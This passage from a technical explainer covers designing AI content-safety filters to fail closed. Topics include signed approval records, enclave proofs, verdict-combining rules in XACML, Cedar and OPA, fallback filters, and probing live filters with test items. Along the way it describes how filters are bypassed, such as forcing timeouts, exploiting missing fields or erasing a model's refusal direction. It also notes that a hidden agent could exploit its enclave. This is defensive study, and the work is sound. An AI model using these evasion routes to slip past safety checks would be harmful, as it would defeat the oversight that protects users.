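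Information can also be lost before hashing. Zhou found that one of CATP's adapters joined the parts of a command with spaces, so a command with the two arguments "a" and "b" produced the same text and hash as one with the single argument "a b". If the command deletes files, no one can tell from the record whether the policy allowed deleting two files, "a" and "b", or one file named "a b". A filter has the same problem if it strips formatting or hidden characters before hashing, so the hash has to cover the exact bytes that the gate will send.

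CATP also writes each decision to disk before it gives permission, and a failed write blocks the action. A service that did the same would have a stored record of every response it delivered, but a full disk would stop it from delivering any more. The whole step added about 85 milliseconds per action in Zhou's tests.

### Proving to an outsider that the filter ran

A signed record convinces the gate, which belongs to the same company as the filter. It doesn't help a user who suspects that the company never ran the filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't alter from outside. Their version runs on Amazon's cloud and works as follows:

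1. The developer publishes a program that contains the filter and handles everything that goes into and out of the agent.
2. The isolated area, or enclave, loads this program and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The developer's private agent runs inside the enclave, under the control of the published program.
4. For each response, the enclave produces a document with the measurement and a hash of the input and response, and Amazon's hardware-backed service signs it.
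5. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the document, along with the hash and Amazon's signature.

The agent stays secret, but if a developer swaps the filter for a weaker one, the measurement changes. Jin and colleagues simulated this by changing a line of the filter's code, and verification detected the change in all 10 attempts. It also detected all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response.

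Inside the enclave, a check with the filter model Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and a response took about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing took another 98 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine that cost 19.2 cents an hour, mainly because it keeps the whole program in memory. An ordinary machine that could run the same agent cost about one cent an hour.

Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside company's servers in these experiments, so the enclave could prove that the published program had called the filter, but not what happened on those servers. A program that approved every response after a timeout would also produce valid proofs, because the measurement identifies the code but doesn't check how it handles errors. A user who wants to know whether the published program fails open has to read its error-handling code or trust someone who has.

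The demonstration was a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. Its signed hash covered the response but not the user's question, so a proof for "Yes, that amount is fine" would be valid whatever the user had asked. The proof is also sent with the response and does not block it, so it protects users only if they or their software reject responses without one.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and a dishonest developer can study the published filter and build an agent that gets around it. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the published program to run commands inside the enclave.

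### Where the guarantee stops

An approval record proves that the filter approved the content, but the filter may be wrong. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tested three filter models mathematically rather than by attacking them. The method defines regions that should contain only harmful content and calculates whether the model scores everything in a region above its blocking threshold. All three models had a counterexample in every configuration the researchers tried, and each of those mistakes would come with a genuine approval record.

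A filter that approves everything also passes every test in the gate. One common cause is an empty list of rules, which the policy version can catch if it is a hash of the rules the filter loaded rather than a number typed into a settings file. With an empty list, the filter reports a different version from the one the gate expects, and the gate withholds everything. But if the rules are right and the model behind them is broken, the version still matches and the records look normal.

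Once CATP has found a policy, it blocks actions after any error, but if it finds no policy file, its check is inactive. A missing policy can therefore be worse than an empty one, because deleting or misplacing one file turns the check off. The gate should treat a missing policy version as a mismatch.

Someone can also reuse a genuine record within its age limit. Including the request's identifier in the hash prevents the record from being used in another conversation, but the same response could still go out twice. To prevent this, the gate can give each record a serial number and keep a list of those it has accepted. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that such a list stops replays, provided it never returns to an earlier state. If the gate crashes and restores yesterday's backup, the list will lack any records accepted since then, and only the age limit will prevent their reuse. The age limit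 needs a reliable clock, because a gate whose clock has stopped will treat old records as fresh.

Output can still bypass the filter after the network is closed. SoundGate's guarantee excludes shared files and shared memory unless the operator blocks those too. Approved text can also bring in unapproved content. For example, it may contain the address of an image that the user's browser loads from elsewhere, and that image can change after the filter approves the address.

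The remaining weakness is that people keep editing the code. In GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, developers had fixed a flaw that let scripts hidden in a report run in the user's browser. They added a cleaning step to two components that display text, but not to a third, the chat panel. Weng and colleagues put a script in one cell of an ordinary table, and it ran in all five attempts. They found 101 such gaps, where a check covers the main path but not the others, in 28 of the 40 agents.

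A later change can undermine `check` without editing it. Suppose an engineer tries to reduce outages by configuring the network library to return a stored reply whenever the filter is down. If the stored reply is an old approval of different content, the hash comparison in line 5 catches it. If the engineer instead writes a helper that fills in the expected hash, line 9 creates a genuine-looking record for content that no filter has processed. With signed records, the helper would also need the filter's private key, so an edit to the application alone couldn't forge a record.

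Khan's software includes a tool that searches an agent's code for effects that bypass the gate, and a team could run a similar search on every proposed change. Khan also proved the central rules of SoundGate correct in a mathematical model, then compared the model with the running program over 12 million operations and found no difference. This is strong evidence about the version he compared, but each later version needs a new comparison.

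## What should happen when only some of several checks fail?

A service that runs several safety filters on the same response needs a rule for combining their verdicts. A safe and simple rule is to rank the verdicts from least to most restrictive (approve, unknown, block) and use the most restrictive verdict any filter returns. The service then delivers a response only if every filter approves it.

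### The most restrictive verdict

For two filters, the rule gives these results:

| | Filter B: approve | Filter B: unknown | Filter B: block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter A: approve** | approve | unknown | block |
| **Filter A: unknown** | unknown | unknown | block |
| **Filter A: block** | block | block | block |

If approve counts as 0, unknown as 1 and block as 2, the combined verdict is the maximum of the individual verdicts.

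Code that checks only for objections releases the response unless a filter blocks it. This rule releases the response in four of the nine cells, including those where one filter approves and the other's result is unknown, while the stricter rule releases it in only one.

As with a single filter, the two rules can differ only when at least one filter has failed. With *n* filters, there are 3ⁿ possible combinations of verdicts. The looser rule releases the response in 2ⁿ of them, and the stricter rule in only one. With six filters, the looser rule releases the response in 64 combinations, 63 of which include at least one failed check.

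The looser rule also lets an attacker get past a filter by making it time out, just as failing open does with a single filter. If filter B times out, filter A's approval is enough to release a response that B would have blocked.

Unknown and block both withhold the response, so which one takes precedence affects only what happens next. After an unknown verdict, retrying the broken filter might still produce an approval, but a retry is pointless once any filter has blocked the response.

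Taking the maximum verdict can approve a response that no filter has checked. If the code starts with "approve" and raises the verdict as results arrive, the verdict stays at "approve" when no filter runs, and a filter missing from the results has no effect. The code should therefore start from a fixed list of required filters and count any missing result as unknown. The release gate should also require an approval record from each filter on that list, all for the same content.

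### XACML's rules for combining decisions

Designers of access-control languages faced this problem long before chatbots. These languages let an organisation write rules about who may do what, and a program checks each request against them. Sometimes the program can't evaluate a rule, for example because the database of job titles is down.

XACML, from the standards body OASIS, is a widely known language of this kind. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) lets a rule produce Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means the rule doesn't concern the request. Indeterminate means the evaluation failed, so it is much like an unknown verdict. OASIS's draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps all four values.

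XACML lets the policy's author choose how to combine the results. Two of the options never return Indeterminate:

- *permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any rule returns Deny, and otherwise Permit.
- *deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any rule returns Permit, and otherwise Deny.

The name "deny-unless-permit" sounds like failing closed, and for a single filter it is. With two filters, it can release a response that one of them has blocked:

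| Verdicts of two filters | Most restrictive verdict | permit-unless-deny | deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, approve | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| approve, unknown | Withholds | Delivers | Delivers |
| approve, block | Withholds | Withholds | Delivers |
| unknown, unknown | Withholds | Delivers | Withholds |
| unknown, block | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| block, block | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |

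A service can still use deny-unless-permit safely if it has a single rule that permits delivery only when every filter has approved. If any verdict is missing, the rule doesn't return Permit, so the service denies delivery.

A third option, *deny-overrides*, comes closest to choosing the most restrictive verdict. A single Deny makes the overall result Deny, but the effect of a failed rule depends on what it could have decided. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* lists three failed results: Indeterminate{P} for a rule that could only have permitted, Indeterminate{D} for one that could only have denied, and Indeterminate{DP} for one that could have done either. In a 2008 discussion on OASIS's mailing list, a participant credited Olav Bandmann with a similar idea, that Indeterminate should carry a set of "potential results".

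Under deny-overrides, Permit plus Indeterminate{P} gives Permit, because the failed rule could only have returned Permit. Permit plus Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate, because the failed rule could have returned Deny. A failed safety filter with the power to veto a response is an example of Indeterminate{D}. The table for filters A and B follows the same reasoning. If one filter blocks, the response is blocked whatever the other would have returned, but if one approves and the other's result is unknown, the outcome depends on the missing result.

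The calling program must still decide what to do with an Indeterminate result. XACML describes a "deny-biased" program, which grants access only if the result is Permit, and a "permit-biased" one, which refuses access only if the result is Deny. A release gate that requires approval records is deny-biased.

### Why Cedar skips a broken rule

Policies in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed, either permit or forbid requests. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. If a policy causes an error, the engine skips it.

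Skipping a broken permit policy can only reduce access, but skipping a broken forbid policy can only increase it. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on mistakes in writing policies, gives an example in which one policy lets everyone connect to any part of a system and another forbids connections to the administrators' part unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true.

The application in the example sets this field for connections from inside the administrators' network, but leaves it out for outside connections instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy is meant to block those outside connections, but reading the missing field causes an error. Cedar then leaves the policy out of its decision and allows the connection.

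Cedar's developers chose this behaviour deliberately. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 handles errors in only one way, though according to a comment in the code, the developers debated others. One test combines a general permit policy with a forbid policy that causes an error, and the test passes only if the decision is Allow.

Cedar's developers use the proof checker Lean to verify properties of a formal model of the language. Cedar guarantees that a satisfied forbid policy overrides every permit policy, but this guarantee doesn't help in the example, because a forbid policy that causes an error is not satisfied.

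Cedar's stated reason for skipping policies that produce errors is that adding one faulty policy to 100 working ones could otherwise make an application deny every request. Cedar also reports which policies failed, so an application can override the decision.

That concern is reasonable for a large collection of policies, most of which don't apply to any given request. It matters less for a chat service with a few filters that must each check every response, because if one filter is broken, no response gets all its checks.

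Even in Cedar, an application could avoid most of the problem without denying every request. Each policy has a scope, which names the users, actions and resources it covers. Checking the scope can't cause an error, and Cedar evaluates the rest of the policy only if the request falls within it. An application that denies a request whenever a forbid policy fails would refuse only the requests that the broken policy covers. In One Cloud Please's example, it would refuse connections to the administrators' part and allow the others. A faulty forbid policy with an unlimited scope would still block every request.

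Developers can also catch many of these errors before the policy takes effect. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema that describes the data they will receive, and it detects a policy that reads an optional field without first testing whether the field exists. A policy that passes won't cause errors as long as the real data matches the schema.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, can use Cedar to decide which tools an agent may call. It describes this design as fail-closed because it denies every call if it can't identify the user. But a forbid policy that reads a missing tool argument could still cause an error. Cedar would skip that policy, and the call could go through unless the toolkit also acts on the error report.

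### Undefined results in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that evaluates policies written in its own language, Rego. A Rego rule that refers to missing data is *undefined*, which is neither true nor false. According to OPA's *Policy Language*, a built-in function that fails also gives an undefined result by default, so that bad input doesn't stop the whole policy.

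For a rule that grants permission, an undefined decision is safe if the calling program requires the answer "true". A program that looks only for an explicit refusal would proceed, because the Open Policy Agent (OPA) server still returns HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and omits the `result` field, according to OPA's *REST API Reference*. Policy authors can prevent this with the line `default allow := false`, which turns an undefined permission into a denial.

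Undefined results are more dangerous in rules that deny. In an example from OPA's documentation, a rule meant to reject software from outside an approved source contains a typo, `kinds` instead of `kind`. The test data contains two violations, but OPA returns an empty list, which the documentation calls "indistinguishable" from the result for data with no violations. When the typo is corrected, OPA reports both violations.

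OPA can find this typo in advance if the author supplies a schema. It also has a strict setting that stops evaluation when a built-in function fails, but a misspelt field isn't a function failure, so that setting wouldn't catch it.

Some cautious-looking rules have the same weakness. In Rego, comparing a missing value with anything gives an undefined result, even if the comparison is "not equal". Consider these two invented rules for a chat service:

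```
deny if input.filter_verdict != "approve"

allow if {
    every check in input.checks { check.verdict == "approve" }
}
```

If the filter crashes and the verdict is missing, the comparison in the `deny` rule is undefined, so the rule doesn't deny the response even though it has no approval. If no checks ran, the `allow` rule allows the response, because it tests whether every check approved and Rego treats "every" as true for an empty list. Starting a maximum at "approve" causes the same problem.

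Negation caused a subtler problem in a rule from Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples*, which restricts anyone whose group is not an administrators' group. If a user belongs to no group, the lookup is undefined. Under Rego's older behaviour, the whole rule then fails silently and the user is not restricted. Open Policy Agent 1.17.0 introduced a fix, but policy authors have to add a line to enable it.

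Other products give policy writers more control over errors, or at least more information about them. In HashiCorp's policy language, Sentinel, an undefined final result counts as false, and the calling program can find out that an undefined value was the cause. Micro Focus' *Result on Condition Error Value* describes a setting that determines whether a condition that fails with an error counts as true or false. The right value depends on the action. For example, if a policy denies access when a condition is met, a failed condition should count as true so that access is still denied. Micro Focus warns that the wrong value can allow what the policy writer wanted to deny, and that conditions that begin "if not" make the logic harder to follow.

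The same pattern is safe in XACML, Cedar and OPA: make every approval a condition for permission and deny by default. In Rego, with two invented filters, it looks like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.harm_filter.verdict == "approve"
    input.privacy_filter.verdict == "approve"
}
```

If either verdict is missing, the permission is undefined and the default applies.

### How much a second filter helps

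Requiring approval from more filters makes an outage more likely. If the imaginary service with 10 million responses a day requires approval from two independent filters, each down 0.5% of the time, at least one is down 1 − 0.995² = 0.9975% of the time. The service then withholds about 99,750 responses a day, compared with 50,000 with one filter.

A fallback filter has the opposite effect, because either filter can supply the verdict. The service consults the fallback only when the main filter's verdict is unknown. It must not do so after a block, because the fallback could then approve harmful content that the main filter caught. The fallback also has to look for the same violations, since a filter that detects personal details can't replace one that detects instructions for weapons. A service with several required checks can give each one a fallback and then take the most restrictive result.

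If the main filter and its fallback fail independently, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time. The service would then withhold only 250 responses a day because of outages.

Independence is a strong assumption, and reliability engineers have a standard way to relax it. Let *q* be the share of the time that each filter is down, and *b* the share of that downtime that comes from causes affecting both at once. Both filters are then down for approximately

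*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

The term *bq* covers shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *b* is 10%, the result is 0.0005 + 0.0045² ≈ 0.00052, or about 0.052%. That is about 5,200 responses a day, roughly 21 times as many as if the checks failed independently, and only about 200 of them come from separate failures that coincide.

| Share of failures that hit both filters (*b*) | Both filters down | Responses without a verdict per day |
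|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025% | 250 |
| 1% | 0.0075% | about 750 |
| 5% | 0.027% | about 2,700 |
| 10% | 0.052% | about 5,200 |
| 50% | 0.25% | about 25,100 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 50,000 |

These values of *b* are illustrative. A real service could estimate its own *b* from the share of the main filter's downtime during which the fallback was also down.

A third filter would barely help if the shared causes affected it too. With *b* at 10%, the squared term becomes a cube and falls almost to zero, but the shared failures still leave about 5,000 responses a day without a verdict. Adding the third filter reduces the number of responses without a verdict by about 200 a day, while halving *b* to 5% reduces it by about 2,500.

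A fallback also has to be good enough to trust. Suppose it catches only 70% of violations. With *b* at 10%, it would check about 44,800 of the 50,000 responses that the main filter fails to check each day. About 45 of those would violate the policy, and the fallback would let about 13 through. Failing open would deliver all 45. Withholding every response would deliver none, but users who asked for something harmless would get no answer.

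### Why filters fail together

Two filters can look separate on a diagram and still depend on the same things:

- **Provider.** An outage at one cloud company can stop both filters. Choosing different vendors may not help if both vendors rent machines from that company.
- **Quota.** Two filters on the same account can run out of requests together. Even with separate quotas, the fallback suddenly receives all the main filter's traffic during an outage and may exceed its own limit.
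- **Parser.** If the same code reads both filters' replies, one bug can make both unreadable. A backup model doesn't fix a broken parser.
- **Deployment.** A single faulty update, wrong setting or expired certificate can disable everything that the team installs together.

The message can also be a shared cause of failure. A very long or convoluted prompt that makes one language model time out may well do the same to another. An attacker can look for such prompts, so *b* could be close to 100% for that attacker's messages even if it is 10% for ordinary traffic.

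A useful fallback therefore runs differently from the main filter. A short set of fixed rules inside the server would keep working during a network outage or after a quota runs out. It would probably catch less than a language model, and a faulty update to the server could still disable it.

### Spreading refusal across a model

Redundancy can also help inside the language model that writes the responses. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that the way models refuse harmful requests often has a single point of failure.

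As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Researchers can average these over harmful prompts that the model refuses and over harmless prompts that it answers, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that is associated with refusing. Other patterns also contribute, but when Coalson and Hong removed this one direction from four models, the models answered far more harmful requests. Jailbreaks appear to exploit the same weakness, since all six that they tried weakened the direction in most cases, by as much as 83%.

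Their remedy is to train the model to refuse without the directions it already relies on:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from the activations at every layer. In mathematical terms, replace each activation vector *h* with *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions.
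3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while those directions are missing, and to keep responding as the original model did to 4,700 harmless ones.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.

Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It reduced the six attacks' average success rate by 90.3% to 97.3% compared with the undefended models. On Gemma2-2B, the average fell from 40.9% to 1.1%.

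An experiment on Llama3-8B suggests that redundancy was the reason. When the researchers removed all ten directions at once after training, only 1% of harmful requests succeeded. They also trained a version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. When they removed all ten from that version, 97% of harmful requests succeeded.

The gains were uneven. An attack called FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, down from 82%. Across all models and attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, against 2.1% for the best competing method, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The new method did better at preserving harmless responses, but Gemma2-9B still answered only 76% of a set of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 100%.

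"Fail-closed" means something weaker here than it does for a release gate. A release gate's guarantee follows from its code and holds whatever caused the failure. Coalson and Hong measured how often six kinds of attack succeeded, and another attack could succeed more often.

The model also still answers unless something makes it refuse. Training adds more pathways that can trigger a refusal, but if an attack suppresses all of them, the model writes the harmful response. This resembles XACML's permit-unless-deny with extra deny rules. A suppressed pathway doesn't return an unknown result either, so the surrounding software has no error to act on.

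The pathways may also share causes of failure, since they belong to one model and come from the same training data. In Llama3-8B, each attack weakened the first five directions by different amounts, an encouraging sign that they may not all fail together. The last five were barely active on any of the prompts, and the researchers suspect that the model learned in later rounds to refuse in ways that their method of finding directions can't detect.

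## How can a filter that answers but no longer works be noticed?

A filter that has loaded the wrong model, an empty list of rules or a bad threshold can approve harmful responses without causing an error. Its approval records are genuine, so the release gate delivers those responses even if the service is designed to fail closed.

In November 2025, the network company Cloudflare (2025) sent a bad file to the software that scores web requests for signs of bots. The newer version failed visibly, returning error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks a likely bot, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. In the filter Cygnal, a score of zero means that a violation is very unlikely, so the same fault would let everything through and few people would complain.

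Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a filter's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any error signal. Nobody supplies the correct verdicts for live messages as they arrive, so a team may not discover the decline until its next offline evaluation, days or weeks later.

### Gray failure

Engineers who run large computer systems call this kind of problem "gray failure". Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, say it occurs when at least one application that uses a system detects a fault but the system's own monitor detects none. In their experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud, gray failure was behind most incidents.

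Many monitors rely on a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the part that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running, the monitor records the program as healthy. In some Azure incidents, customers' virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the monitor by a local route that avoided the faulty network connection. Azure took no action until a customer reported the problem.

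A typical health check for a safety filter has the same weakness. It confirms that the filter is running, or that it returns a well-formed reply to "hello", so a filter with no rules will pass. Users are also less able to notice a failed safety filter than a fault in one of Azure's virtual machines, because a harmless response looks the same whether or not the filter checked it.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One researcher assembled this small sample, which excludes failures that nobody has found.

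### Judges that answered cleanly and caught almost nothing

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, got both unreadable and useless verdicts when they looked for an openly available model to grade the psychological safety of chatbots. They used 3,000 chatbot messages from 20 scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. A judge model had to explain its reasoning and then give scores from 0 to 5 in JSON on measures such as how well the chatbot handled a crisis. A score below a set level counted as a failure.

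They screened seven open models with the same prompt, parser and number of retries, and six were unusable:

| Model | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| llama3.1-8b | Unreadable answers | 22% of items readable |
| mistral-nemo | Unreadable answers | 47% of items readable |
| gemma2-9b | Unreadable answers | 56% of items readable |
| qwen3-14b | Missed failures | Recall 0.02 |
| qwen3-8b | Missed failures | Recall 0.00 |
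| phi4 | Missed failures | Recall 0.00 |

When Keeman and Keeman ran qwen3-14b as a judge on all 3,000 messages, it flagged 0.5% of them, while the combined scores of three commercial models flagged 14.9%. Those three models were the reference for recall, the share of failures that the judge caught, in this run. They often disagreed with one another, so recall here measures agreement with other models, not with the truth. Even so, a judge that gives nearly every message a 4 or 5 is useless as a filter.

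A strict parser would expose the first three models immediately. A service that fails closed would withhold about 78% of its responses if it used llama3.1-8b as its filter, and users would complain within minutes. If it used phi4 instead, the filter's answers would pass the parser and the service would deliver almost every response.

The seventh model, Gemma-4-26B, gave readable answers but had a recall of 0.31, so Keeman and Keeman trained it further. On nearly every item, their first trained version left out the field that reports a crisis, but the parser still accepted 96.9% of its replies. A parser that required every field would have rejected the replies that lacked this one.

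### Sending test items through the live filter

Huang and colleagues recommend probes that imitate what real applications do. A separate program can probe a live safety filter this way by sending it test items, which are pieces of content with known correct verdicts. If the filter approves a test item it should block, the program has direct evidence of a fault. Tests before release can't replace this, because a filter may load the wrong rules weeks later.

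Test items have to take the same path as ordinary content:

- To test an output filter, the program should submit a prewritten harmful response at the point where the model's responses normally enter. If it sends a harmful prompt instead, the model will probably refuse, and the filter will correctly approve the refusal.
- The wording should vary. If the service stores verdicts for repeated text, a filter that broke an hour ago could appear to pass with an old verdict.
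- Some items should be harmless, to detect a filter that blocks everything.
- Some should be long or difficult. Leong found that half of simple harmless prompts got a valid score from the reasoning model o3 with a limit of about 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with added attack text needed about 117. With a limit between the two, easy test items would often pass while many attacks got no verdict.

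A team also has to agree on the correct verdicts in advance. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, jaehyung1.lee (2026) reported that Azure had begun to pass prompts it used to block as highly violent, although the customer had changed no settings. The examples were requests for news, one about technology, so the change may have been an improvement. The customer accepted new filter settings, and nobody confirmed a fault.

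Faults can also affect only some servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the AI company mistakenly sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users noticed worse responses, but the company's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

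If 0.8% of a service's traffic went to a broken filter server, there would be only a 15% chance that at least one of 20 test items sent by the ordinary route would reach it (1 − 0.992²⁰). The testing program should therefore also send items directly to each filter server.

Test items also need to come from accounts in every group of users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use turned off blocking and logging for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. An alarm based on the filter's logs could not have caught this, because the filter wrote none for this traffic, but a test item sent from a contractor's account would have revealed the gap on the first day. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged ones that did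 not come from its own teams or deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### How many test items are enough

Suppose a healthy filter catches 95% of violations. The testing program sends it 20 violating test items and raises an alarm if it catches 15 or fewer. If the filter's true catch rate is *p* and the items are independent, the probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to 15,

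where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items the filter catches.

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm per batch |
|---|---|
| 95% (healthy) | 0.3% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |
| 0% (approves everything) | 100% |

Twenty items are plenty to detect an empty rule list and good enough to detect a fall to 60%. They are poor at detecting a fall to 90%, even though that doubles the number of violations the filter misses. The program would need roughly 500 items to catch that fall about 95% of the time with the same rate of false alarms. At 20 new items an hour, collecting them takes about a day.

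Small declines are hard to find even with much larger tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to write more briefly, which the company added to its coding assistant in April 2026 after weeks of testing had shown no harm. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If a filter's catch rate fell from 95% to 92%, the 20-item alarm would go off in only about 2% of batches.

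The alarm can miss a severe decline that affects only a narrow range of harms. Suppose the 20 items cover ten kinds of harm, two for each, and the filter stops detecting one kind altogether. The filter will miss those two items, but the alarm requires five misses, so it will go off only about 6% of the time. A second alarm for missing both items of any one kind would always detect this fault. It would also go off falsely in about 2.5% of batches, so the team might run a larger batch before acting on it.

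The formula assumes a fresh random sample in each batch. If the program reuses the same items and the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, a healthy filter's results will not vary, so even one changed verdict is worth investigating. Fixed items are therefore more sensitive to a change in the filter, but they don't test how it handles different kinds of content. A team can use both fixed items and random samples.

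### Alarms on live traffic

A sudden fall in the share of real messages that the filter blocks can also reveal a fault, because real messages far outnumber test items. The imaginary service with 10 million responses a day would normally block about 396 an hour. If its filter's catch rate fell to 60%, it would block 250. Chance alone typically moves the hourly count by about 20, so the fall would stand out within an hour.

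A service with only 10,000 responses a day would block fewer than ten of them. Even with a working filter, about two-thirds of its hours would have no blocks, and a stretch without blocks would have to last about 15 hours before its probability fell to the 0.3% above. Small services therefore depend more on test items.

Block rates also change for reasons unrelated to the filter's condition. A school holiday may bring different users, and a wave of attacks may raise the number of blocks enough to hide a decline in the filter. The alarm should compare similar periods, such as the same hour of the week, and count blocks on each route separately, because a total can hide a route where blocks have stopped.

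Leong's monitor uses the filter's scores instead of its final verdicts, so it gets information from every message. It compares recent scores with a fixed sample from a period when the filter was known to work. For each possible score, it calculates the share of messages at or below that score in each group, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the shares exceeds a limit. This is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples.

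In 800 trials with four filters and five kinds of change, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes. With a window of 100 messages, detection took about 40 messages on average. But most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is far more abrupt than most real shifts. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic, unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, which could be because of the users or the filter.

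If the filter is a language model, a live service could also log the sum of the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe" for each verdict. Zhang and colleagues report the average of this sum for each run to guard against reading the wrong token. A fall well below 1 suggests that the filter has a new output format or the wrong prompt template. This check would miss a judge like phi4, because a model that is confidently wrong also gives nearly all the probability to those two words.

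### Checks when the filter loads or changes

Some faults are easiest to catch at start-up, before the filter handles any messages. The filter can extend the hash check on its rules to its model file and threshold, and refuse to run if anything differs from what the team published. Checking the model's name is not enough, because compressed versions of the same model can behave differently. When Keeman and Keeman compressed their judge in two ways, the smaller version cut off about 16% of its answers, while the larger one gave clean output 99.7% of the time.

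A matching hash proves only that the filter loaded what the team published. If the team published an empty list by mistake, the hash will still match, so the filter should also check that the number of rules is plausible. Cloudflare's file normally listed about 60 features that its software uses to recognise bots. A database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed the number above 200, the software's fixed limit. A check against the previous count could have rejected the file and kept the old one in use. Cloudflare replaced this file every few minutes, so the check has to run at every load, not only at start-up.

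A filter's threshold can become wrong even if nobody edits it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied filters that read the internal activations of the model they protect. They set each filter to block 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and left the filter unchanged. In 10 of 18 cases, the filter blocked at least twice as many harmless prompts as before, and in the worst case it blocked 15% of them.

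In one case, the share of harmful prompts that the filter caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2. A common measure of filter quality, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973. This measure ignores the threshold, so it can stay high even if nearly all the scores fall below it, as long as their order stays the same.

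Shire and Kim propose storing some harmless prompts and scoring them again after each update. From the average and spread of the new scores, a program can estimate the share of harmless prompts the filter now blocks. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this method flagged 92% of those where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on the order of the scores flagged only 2% of the combinations where the rate had changed that much. Even a sharp fall in this rate is a warning, because the filter may also have become more lenient with harmful prompts.

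Harmless prompts can't reveal every loss in the filter's ability to detect harm. When Shire and Kim tampered with an update so that the filter missed more of one kind of harm, both checks sometimes failed to detect the change. Testing the filter with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each kind of harm caught all of those cases.

### Letting the permission to approve expire

An alarm helps only if someone responds, and on Twitter, by Stamos's account, nobody was looking at the dashboard. The release gate can act on its own if the filter's permission to approve expires unless recent test items succeeded. A separate testing program sends a batch every 10 minutes and issues a signed health pass if the filter does well enough. The gate then has three more conditions:

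```
and is_genuine(health_pass)
and health_pass.filter_id == record.filter_id
and 0 <= now() - health_pass.time <= 900
```

The `filter_id` identifies the server and the exact version of the filter, so a pass for one server can't cover another. The last line makes each pass valid for 15 minutes. The filter must not have the key that signs the passes, or a faulty filter could renew its own pass.

If the imaginary service's filter began to approve everything just after passing a batch, it would fail the next batch 10 minutes later, and its permission would run out 5 minutes after that. About 104 violations would reach users in those 15 minutes, compared with 5 if the filter were working. The permission also runs out if the testing program crashes, because the passes stop, and the gate then withholds every response even if the filter still works.

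False alarms now matter more because they can stop the service. With 144 independent batches a day, a healthy filter would fail one about every three days. The testing program can use the remaining 5 minutes to send a second batch of new items and let the permission expire only if the filter fails both. A healthy filter would then lose its permission about once every three years, and a filter that had fallen to 60% would still fail both batches 90% of the time.

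## What does blocking on failure cost, and when is passing defensible?

Failing closed withholds far more acceptable responses than violations. The imaginary service's filter is down for 50,000 of its 10 million daily responses. Blocking all 50,000 would stop 50 violations but also withhold 49,950 acceptable responses, or 999 for each violation.

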